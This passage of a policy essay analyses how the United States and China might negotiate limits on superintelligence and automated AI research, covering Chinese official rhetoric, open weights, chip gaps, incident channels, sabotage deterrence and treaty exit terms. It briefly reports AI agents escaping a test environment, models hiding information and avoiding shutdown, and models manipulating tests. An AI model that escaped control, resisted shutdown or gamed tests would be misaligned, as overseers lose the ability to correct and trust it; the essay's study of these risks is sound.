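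Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, argues that if people want intelligent machines, they "cannot make them completely obey" and have to give them some freedom. This is a problem for the official language, because someone who accepts the argument could still support human approval of important steps but would doubt that AI can be both highly intelligent and "always" under control.

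### Those who doubt the danger or the motive

Five months before the warning about survival, *Qiushi*'s publisher ran a much calmer account in another of its journals, *Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿). In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), Yang Jianlei writes that AI is a tool of production, not mysterious "digital life". Yang considers panic about machines replacing people a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes, and is more worried by China's shortage of advanced training chips. But Yang also writes that people do not really want AI to become another mind, independent of humans. Someone who thinks superintelligence is neither likely nor desirable would lose nothing by agreeing not to build it.

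ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an article in which Jiang Yuhao argues that AI investment has brought few gains outside the technology industry, and that current models can handle only explicit, repetitive tasks. American productivity figures are consistent with the first claim. The second was already hard to defend in October 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, although a mathematical proof is explicit and a computer can check it.

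A more political argument is that the danger comes from American capitalism. In a September commentary in the Beijing Youth Daily, *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* (于, 2026), Yu Yongjie asked why anxiety about AI was "hot" in the West and "cold" in China. Yu answered that Americans expect rich companies to capture their government and use technology for themselves, while Chinese people trust the state to correct anything that threatens society. On this view, the people to fear are those who hold the "deadly weapon". Yu does not call the anxiety groundless, but implies that American companies should be restrained and that China already has the necessary restraint.

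This argument doesn't account for accidents. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment though no one at the company wanted them to, and a strong state could make a similar mistake. A state that controls its companies could order them to stop more easily than the American government could, but it would also have to notice the danger and want them to stop.

Some in China also distrust American motives. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), Zhou Li accuses the United States of using export controls and technical standards to turn its lead in AI into global hegemony. Qing Yuan complains that some countries turn everything about AI into a security question. The Straits Times reports that Beijing rejected the September warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering".

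Chinese critics do not necessarily deny every risk. Zhou Li acknowledges experiments in which models hid information or tried to avoid being shut down. The critics suspect that Americans would use the risk to their own advantage. This suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic has called for both slower frontier development and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which helps followers catch up. A country that is behind has good reason to ask whether a pause is meant to keep it there. A narrow limit would address this concern better than a general pause, because China could still catch up in everything below the limit.

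### What the companies are aiming for

Chinese companies talk about self-improving AI as a product goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that artificial general intelligence was only the start and that the final aim was superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then helps them by acting on its own, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba had already announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan (more than $50 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

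Zhipu, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, while Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Both remarks are ambiguous. A self-training model might only write its own practice problems, which is now an ordinary technique, or it might run the whole process from first experiment to finished successor. Calling the idea plain could mean that it is obvious and everyone will do it, or that people make too much fuss about it. Neither speaker seems to think AI self-improvement should be forbidden.

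ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising route to artificial general intelligence, but that they don't expect software alone to drive a rapid intelligence explosion. The new Five-Year Plan lists artificial general intelligence separately from general-purpose large models, so Beijing probably means more by the term than versatile chatbots. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are serious about building human-level AI, but not yet about building machines far beyond it.

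If this is right, China might find a ban on superintelligence easier to accept than a limit on automated research, because few officials expect or have asked for superintelligence, while Chinese scientists hope automated research will get them to a goal in the national plan. Americans who fear a sudden intelligence explosion often prefer the limit, because they regard automated research as the dangerous part and superintelligence as its result.

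Chinese companies also have a practical reason to want agents that do research. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Tang Jie of Zhipu said on a panel with leaders from Tencent and Alibaba that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", though Zhou Li claims in a later essay that it keeps shrinking. Tang wanted companies to measure how much intelligence they gain for each unit of resources. A company that has fewer chips than its rivals and thinks it is behind will be reluctant to give up an efficient way of finding better algorithms.

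### Open weights

The clearest Chinese commitment in practice is to publish models. Zhou Li lists three releases from the summer of 2026 whose parameters anyone can download: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Using them costs a fraction of the price of comparable closed American models, sometimes less than a tenth. Xi encouraged open-source AI in July, and Chen and Gu present the release of Kimi K3 as a sign of national strength.

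Releasing open models also has a strategic purpose for China. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng compares it to Mao's plan of encircling the cities from the countryside. China wins over foreign developers and poorer countries first, and its influence grows from there. A treaty that restricted open weights would therefore deprive China of customers and allies as well as software.

Open weights are hard to reconcile with AI that stays "always under human control", because the human controlling a copy could be anyone. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, a common level of compression, the parameters alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 H100 chips, just above the 16 that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. GLM-5.3, with 743 billion parameters, would fit on five. Anyone with an eight-chip server, a size Scher thinks inspectors could hardly detect,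 could run it and remove its safeguards.

Chinese officials could reply that outsiders can inspect open models, and that a few closed American systems would concentrate power dangerously. Both points are fair for today's models, but they weaken as downloadable models get better at AI research.

### Which limit the official language could support

Chinese statements about AI match Chinese actions most closely on adoption. Officials want AI in factories, hospitals and homes, and Chen and Gu report that more than 30% of larger manufacturers have adopted it and more than 600 million people use generative AI. A limit on only superintelligence and automated AI research would leave nearly all of this use unaffected. The state also supervises AI services, in line with its statements about control. According to the ChatGPT answer that Cowhig quotes, 748 generative AI services had registered nationally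 by the end of 2025, and companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. If those figures are right, Beijing has much of what it needs to enforce a limit at home. But companies report to regulators, not the public, so a foreign government would learn little from the reports.

Qing Yuan warns that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but Alibaba and Zhipu aim for AI that improves or trains itself, and none of the official texts requires them to stop. American companies are also inconsistent. Anthropic, for example, calls for pacing, but its plans for its own research conflict with that. Still, American companies have asked for a slower pace, while in China that request has come from scientists such as Zeng.

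| Form of limit | Chinese language in its favour | Main obstacle in China |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of every AI-built successor | "Always under human control", and Fang's rule against self-approval | Approval could become a formality |
| Ban on superintelligence | AI as a "trusted tool", and Zeng's call for safety first | Alibaba's stated aim |
| Slower automated AI research | Zeng's "slow down a bit" and Zhou Bowen's balance of safety and capability | No official support, and a promising route to a national goal |
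| Cap on chips or training compute | Almost none | Anger at export controls, and a belief that China is behind |
| Restrictions on open weights | Almost none | Xi's support for open source |

Requiring human approval fits the official language best. Beijing could present it as an application of a phrase it already uses, without admitting that China should slow down or that Americans were right to raise the alarm. A ban on superintelligence is the next best fit. If AI has to remain a tool, as Xi, Yang and Xinhua all want in different ways, a machine that has its own goals and surpasses everyone is already contrary to official policy. The ban would still need a definition of superintelligence, and Alibaba would have to change its plans, or at least its public statements.

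Requiring human approval is the limit China could most easily accept, but it is also the one that would restrain automated research least. Approval would matter only if reviewers had to understand the work, had enough time to study it, and could refuse without being overruled by an executive. Neither Fang's rules nor Qing's call for red lines covers these conditions, which would determine whether "human control" restrained the research or was only a formality.

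## Terms on which the United States and China might agree

Each government would consider how much a limit improved safety, whether it left its country ahead of, level with or behind its rival, and for how long.

### Close in models, far apart in chips

China is much closer to the United States in models than in computing power. Sebastian Raschka calculated that in early December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates a longer lag in hacking skills. Both figures compare models that the public can use. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the laboratories may be wider.

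The gap in chips is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the national gap, but the difference is partly due to a national constraint: Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

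American policy helps keep the gap wide. The best American chip China can buy is Nvidia's H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reported Chinese orders for more than 2 million H200s. Working together at 40% of top speed, that many chips could repeat Grok 4's training in about a week. But Bessent now describes a "paucity of orders". Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted earlier that Beijing had signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei products and let foreign chips fill the gaps.

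### The height of the ceiling

A limit could hold each country's AI at its current level, or it could stop both countries at the same level. If China is six months behind and both countries' models improve at the same pace, China would reach a shared limit six months after the United States.

| Form of limit | When the United States stops | When China stops | How long the American lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
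| Each country stays at its present level | Now | Now, six months behind | As long as the agreement |
| Shared ceiling at the present American level | Now | In 6 months | 6 months |
| Shared ceiling one year's progress higher | In 12 months | In 18 months | 18 months |

Gan found that a follower slows down when it has no leader that is still advancing to learn from. Under either shared ceiling, that slowdown would add about six months to the time China needs to catch up.

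A freeze is the version China has most reason to refuse, because it would lock in the American lead. Under a shared ceiling, China would eventually catch up, and would do so soonest if the ceiling were close to what American companies have already built. If negotiators cared only about which country was ahead, the Chinese would therefore want a low ceiling on models, and the Americans would want a higher ceiling or a freeze.

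These preferences are reversed for chips. A cap at each country's present stock would keep China far behind. An equal cap would let China catch up only if it were set well above China's present stock, and even then China would need years to make or buy the chips. Chinese negotiators could therefore want a low ceiling on models and a high one on chips, and the Americans the opposite. Choosing the higher figure for both would give each side something it wanted, but breakout times would be short.

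The two countries might also agree on a fixed ratio. AI Frontiers suggests pegging the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own, so that the United States keeps a steady advantage and still sells chips. Japan accepted an unfavourable ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty, but later demanded parity and, when refused, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The ratio had lasted about a dozen years, which would be a long time in AI, but Japan's decision to leave shows that a country may accept second place only temporarily.

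### Who loses more from a limit on automated research

The earlier formula for research growth gives a rough estimate of how this limit would affect the two countries' relative speed. Suppose American companies have ten times as much computing power for research as Chinese ones, with equally good algorithms and about as many human researchers. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 on compute, American algorithms would improve about 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). Once AI does all the research, the country with ten times the chips can also run ten times as many artificial researchers, so its algorithms would improve ten times as fast.

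Automation matters even more if labour and chips are poor substitutes. If the formula uses an elasticity of 0.5, the American advantage is only a factor of about 1.7 while people do the research, because there are too few researchers to make full use of the chips. Once the research is automated, the advantage is again a factor of ten.

Chinese companies hope that automated research will make up for their shortage of chips, but it could help their American rivals more. A limit on automated research would prevent the United States from turning its lead in chips into a much larger lead in research. On this reasoning, Beijing has a stronger interest in the limit than any Chinese official has expressed. The reasoning leaves out ideas that spread from American companies to Chinese ones, which would let China share in some of the faster progress. It also assumes that Chinese companies cannot get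 many more chips.

Washington would give up the tool most likely to make its lead decisive. In return it would get more time to solve the safety problems and, if inspection worked, some assurance that a Chinese company was not automating its research in secret. American companies would also keep their extra chips for serving customers. The bargain seems good for a government that fears losing control of AI, but poor for one that mainly fears losing the race. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

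### Trade as a threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

Carlsmith's example helps show how a US threat to throttle trade could work. In it, rushing while the rival holds back is worth 0.5 to a country, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value the country puts on the resulting world order. Suppose China values an order in which it stays second at 0.5. Restraint is then worth 0.45, so China would rather rush. If throttled trade reduced the value of rushing by a fifth, to 0.4, China would do better to hold back. A better offer could have the same effect. If the deal let China catch up with the United States, and China valued that order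 at 0.6, restraint would be worth 0.54 and the United States would not need the threat.

Lost trade probably would not reduce the value of rushing by anything like a fifth. A government that expected superintelligence to determine the world order would not give it up for a few years' exports. A government that thought superintelligence was a fantasy would care more about the exports, but it would also have little reason to refuse a ban on superintelligence. The threat of lost trade seems most useful against a government that thinks automated research would be valuable but not decisive.

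The United States already withholds most advanced chips from China, so to use them as leverage it would have to offer to lift the restrictions in exchange for a limit. So far it has kept the two subjects separate. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls stayed out of the September talks. The Carnegie Endowment saw no sign that Trump had received anything from China in return for allowing H200 sales. An offer to lift the restrictions will also lose value as China's own chips improve.

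Throttling ordinary trade would hurt China more, but China could retaliate. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the supply of Chinese rare earths as an unresolved issue. It also reports that Trump asked Xi to buy more from American farmers, who sold China about $17 billion of produce in 2024. A president who wants those sales to grow would find it hard to threaten them convincingly. Bessent says the United States wants to "de-risk" its economic ties with China, not cut them.

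Goldstein and Salib are more persuasive about the obstacle than about the remedy. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had spent more than a decade building towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Anyone who connects arms control with the Soviet collapse will suspect that a cap on AI is meant to keep China weak, even though arms control did not cause the collapse. A threat to restrict trade would strengthen that suspicion.

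### Talks that ask neither side to give anything up

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to exchange methods for testing models and making them safer. The two sides would not bargain, which would avoid the question of rank. Subjects would include hacking; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Chip controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to restrict open models would stay off the agenda.

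They call this approach "parallel," a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan. Each country would adopt the safeguards it thought were good ideas, whether or not the other did the same. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Xi and Biden both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and where to make the statement, but neither made its policy depend on the other's.

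The approach could start at once, provided the right people attend. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

But parallel action works only for safeguards that a country would want even if its rival did nothing. Slowing automated research, unlike keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons, puts a country behind unless its rival slows down too, so each side's restraint has to depend on the other's. The exchanges could still prepare for a limit, for example by giving both countries the same tests. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines might follow a gradual process of building confidence. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, that process might not finish in time.

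They wrote in July 2026, a week before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, and did not list automated AI research among the risks. The subject would be easy to add, since both sides could compare how they supervise research agents without promising to use fewer of them.

### Unequal constraints

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to achieve more. In the passages that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, McGuire hopes for safety agreements that would restrict Chinese AI development to some degree and American capabilities modestly. Those two limits are similar. The larger inequality is that McGuire wants to tighten export controls at the same time, to keep the greatest possible lead over China, and would leave those controls out of the safety talks.

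This might be the easiest deal to defend in Congress, but China would have little reason to sign it. China would accept limits on its models while the United States kept restricting its access to chips, so it would get neither equal treatment nor compensation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also recommends combining a targeted dialogue with maximum pressure, and says China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. If that is correct, China would be even less likely to keep a commitment it thought unfair.

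### Agreeing when to brake

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) comes closest to proposing a narrow limit. Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, argues that even without shared values or trust, the two countries need only agree that neither gains from losing control of an AI system that can copy itself, build its own successor or evade oversight.

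Wagman proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs rather than set a permanent speed limit on development. These signs could include rapid growth in automated AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual rise in computing. If they showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards, the two countries would slow or stop specified development steps. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that each country is better off complying.

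A government that expects no intelligence explosion would give up little by signing this, as with IFP's thresholds. The two countries would also find it easier to agree before either came close to a warning sign. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its own threshold, which suggests that there may already be little time left.

The question of which country leads comes up again when a developer reaches a warning sign, and the first to do so will probably be an American company. If only that company has to slow down, China catches up and may overtake it. If everyone has to slow down, China stays behind because an American company reached the warning sign.

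A compromise would be a shared ceiling at the leader's level, as listed in the table. The leader would stop at the level where it reached the warning sign, and the follower could continue to that level but no further. China would not be stuck in second place in models, and the United States would keep its advantage in chips. If China's lag were three to seven months, the United States would give up a fairly short lead and could ask for inspections in return. Easing some chip restrictions as China let inspectors in would give China another reason to comply, though MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any trade of chips for restraint.

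To know where the ceiling was under this compromise, Chinese developers and inspectors would need a fairly exact account of what the leading American model could do, and American companies may not want to provide one. The limit would also have to restrict how China caught up, since using unlimited research agents to reach the ceiling would break the rule the ceiling was meant to support.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

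The governments have agreed on much less than these proposals, except for the kind of exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander wanted. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system that each country could use to tell the other about AI incidents that threatened national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

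Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced a formal dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Center for American Progress had urged both governments to explore pacing in the dialogue, but the two announced only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Such a channel could prevent a panic if one country's AI agents accidentally attacked the other's computers. It would not reveal a secret research programme, because each government decides what to send.

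On 29 September the leading American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could be useful to a later agreement because they will learn how the companies work. But the accord is voluntary, does not slow anyone down and does not include China, so Beijing has no reason to treat it as an American concession.

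Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance quotes him as saying that day, "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI." Threatening to restrict trade to secure a limit makes little sense until the American president wants that limit.

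Bessent reported a more definite result: humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This extends the idea behind the 2024 nuclear statement to other weapons. However, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention this result, and reports only Xi's more general wish for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI "always" under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

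Negotiators could extend the principle that a human must approve major military operations by also requiring human approval before AI builds its own successor. Of the possible limits, this one also fits Chinese official language best. It would be harder to apply to automated research than to an attack, though, because the research consists of thousands of small decisions rather than a single event that somebody can authorise.

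### What "Super Intelligence" means in these agreements

The American and Chinese accounts of the September agreement are worded almost identically, except that the American one refers to superintelligence where the Chinese one refers to AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Someone who reads only the American announcements could think that the two countries are already negotiating about superintelligence.

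"Super Intelligence" in the American version is Trump's name for AI. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to Berkowitz, the White House said that both sides had agreed to the new name, but the State Council did not use it. Neither version commits anyone to limiting superintelligence itself.

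If the two texts of a treaty used different names in this way, each government could accuse the other of breaking a promise it had never made. Both texts would need to define the restricted systems or activities without relying on either name.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will have to deal with tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires in January. Analysts warn in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new chip restrictions could test the improved relations. The two leaders are very unlikely to agree to limit automated research there. A more realistic step would be to agree that the incident channel covers any AI system that escapes its developer's control or starts to train a successor without approval. Neither country would have to slow down, but their experts would have to start writing a shared definition of the research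 that a limit would cover.

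## Responding to a breach and deciding when to lift the limit

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 does not cover how either country may respond if the other breaks a limit on AI. A government could threaten to sabotage its rival's project, which requires no treaty, or impose penalties that both sides had accepted beforehand. Negotiators would also have to settle how the limit ends, since governments are unlikely to sign a restriction they can never lift.

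### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the sabotage threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that any great power would disable a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence that could dominate that power, or escape control and destroy everyone. If every government expects this, none gains much by trying to build one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge for an attack, MAIM would stop a project before it finished.

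The sabotage would escalate in steps. A government might first secretly spoil a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To prevent mistakes, states would tell each other which projects they considered threatening, build data centres far from cities, and develop ways to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

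In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, which is close to what a narrow limit would forbid. They distinguish it from today's research, which people do with AI assistance.

### Whether a rival would notice

A missile launch is unmistakable, but research could become fully automated in many small steps, none of which would obviously justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, consider this one of the main differences from nuclear deterrence. Anthropic's experience supports their view. Even with internal data, Anthropic and METR were both unsure in August 2026 whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research, and a foreign intelligence agency would have far less information.

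Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But automated research would be harder to notice than an attack that took down the power grid, because it could run for months in a data centre that looked the same as before.

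AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a government could raise a false alarm or miss a real superintelligence project. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a superintelligence project. They might also count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed far less hardware than they expected. A narrow limit makes both errors more likely, because permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips.

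Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow them. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft agreement, argues that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see and so would need the inspections before it could make the threat meant to secure them. Spies might provide enough information to make the threat credible without inspections, but spying on a rival's laboratory looks much the same as stealing its methods.

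A government would also have to know whose project it had found, which could be difficult if the work ran on rented chips abroad. The victim of sabotage might not know who was responsible either. Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence doesn't depend on the victim knowing, because fear of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur is. They are right about the fear, but the early steps are supposed to be warnings, and a company that lost a training run to anonymous sabotage might blame a software fault or the wrong country.

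### Whether sabotage would work in time

Abecassis worries that fully automated research could reach a decisive result before a rival responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. The growth formula used earlier gives them some support. If a rival took four months to detect the breach and three to respond, the violator would have seven months. If the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency took three months and each later one came slightly sooner, algorithms would be about six times as efficient by the end of that period. That is about 20 months of normal progress, which is serious but not obviously decisive. But the formula can't rule out a much faster start, and detection without inspectors may take longer than four months.

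Sabotage might also only delay the project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay. A developer whose computing power grew fourfold a year would make up an 11% loss in about a month. Abecassis has taken part in war games in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and has never seen sabotage stop either side. A delay could still be enough for a country six months behind, if it used the time to catch up. But a government that believed superintelligence would secure its future permanently would probably carry on despite the delay.

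The sabotage could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's threat of nuclear retaliation for destructive cyberattacks might apply to an attack on American AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja use this threat as an example to show that vague threats work, but it also gives China a reason not to carry out the sabotage.

Threatening to attack AI projects is safer if mild forms of attack can still work. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore discourages states from protecting their AI projects too heavily. If defences stopped spies and hackers, rivals would have only missiles left, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that this would be dangerously unstable. But companies have good reasons to improve security, since weak defences also let in criminals and make models easier to steal. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk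 and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience, mutual restraint and assurances to threats of preventive war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are really describing the dangers of a race to superintelligence. Governments will consider sabotage anyway, so they should discuss in advance what would provoke it. This is a good argument for hotlines and early warnings, but it doesn't show that sabotage could enforce a narrow limit. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see those much more easily, but threatening chipmaking or large data centres would also threaten ordinary commercial AI.

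### Graduated responses under an agreement

An agreement could require several steps between a suspicion and an attack. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the accuser is not satisfied, the agreement's executive council can call an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. The process could take about a week, which is fast for a treaty. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site while inspectors waited to enter, but this would not prevent a company from stopping its research agents and deleting their logs, which could take only minutes.

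If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

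The council's voting rule would prevent most of this from working between the two superpowers. At first the council would consist of the United States and China and could act only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Both can also veto Security Council resolutions. That would leave a clause that lets any member take protective actions by itself if it has credible evidence. That member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to treat a measured action as aggression.

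A serious dispute between the United States and China could end in much the same threats as under MAIM, though with clearer rules. The precedents that Scher and colleagues give for protective actions, such as the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 air strikes on Iran, all targeted countries without nuclear weapons. The draft caps inspections at 20 a year in each country. It would be stronger if each superpower could demand some of those inspections without the other's consent.

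Other governments could also cut off the violator's supply of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposed agreements, notes that few companies control this supply. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, new chips and better algorithms contribute equally to growth in effective compute, so a violator that got no new chips would take twice as long to reach a given level. If the forbidden system needed four times the violator's present effective compute, getting there would take about 15 months instead of under eight.

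But the violator would keep the chips it already had. The penalty would also be available mostly to the United States, since China's only comparable hold over American chip supplies is its rare earths. Export controls already impose part of the penalty.

Four of the eight proposals include kill switches. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. A switch could work in time without anyone having to bomb anything, but it would cut off any hospitals and banks that used those chips. Both governments would also have to trust that neither hackers nor an angry rival would use it in an unrelated crisis.

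A breach has to be found before anyone can respond to it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, the search for hidden chips will fail before other parts of enforcement do. Satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, but they may miss smaller ones.

### Conditions for lifting a limit

Treaties offer little guidance on how to end a limit once it has achieved its purpose. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) reviews agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate accord. None of them sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has succeeded. Their exit terms mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

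Finke wants a condition for lifting the limit that measures the real danger, leaves governments in control, is easy to confirm and has a good precedent, in that order of importance. Every candidate falls short on at least one of these criteria. A date is easy to confirm but is unrelated to safety. A period without serious AI incidents would be weak evidence, because only permitted systems would have been running, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. A council of experts could estimate how much lifting the limit would raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, but governments might not want to give up the decision.

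Technical tests are more exact, but passing one may prove little. Finke describes an exercise in which well-rewarded testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a model on ten test cases. None succeeded on all ten, but when the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose safety conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and the members would have to approve them. The plan is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised mainly research and agreed on binding cuts two years later. The AI restrictions, by contrast, would apply from the start, and only the conditions for relaxing them would come later.

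Scher and colleagues would instead keep their agreement in force indefinitely. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but could still be too short. They suggest conditions for lifting the agreement, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse and a global AI project under international monitoring. They also want an established consensus that the safety methods work, similar to the one the October 2025 statement calls for.

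| | Finke's recommendation | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
| Who relaxes the limit | The members, on proposals from a new body | The executive council, by consensus |
| If governments disagree | The limit expires | The limit stays |
| Notice for withdrawal | Four months | Twelve months |
| Chips of a country that leaves | It keeps them | It gives them up or disables them |

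How each plan handles disagreement between governments may matter more than the number of years. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse both the safety conditions and the extension, then wait for the limit to expire. Under the MIRI draft, a government that benefited from the limit could keep it in place after the danger had passed. The MIRI rule is safer if superintelligence could kill everyone, but it might push a frustrated government to leave the agreement.

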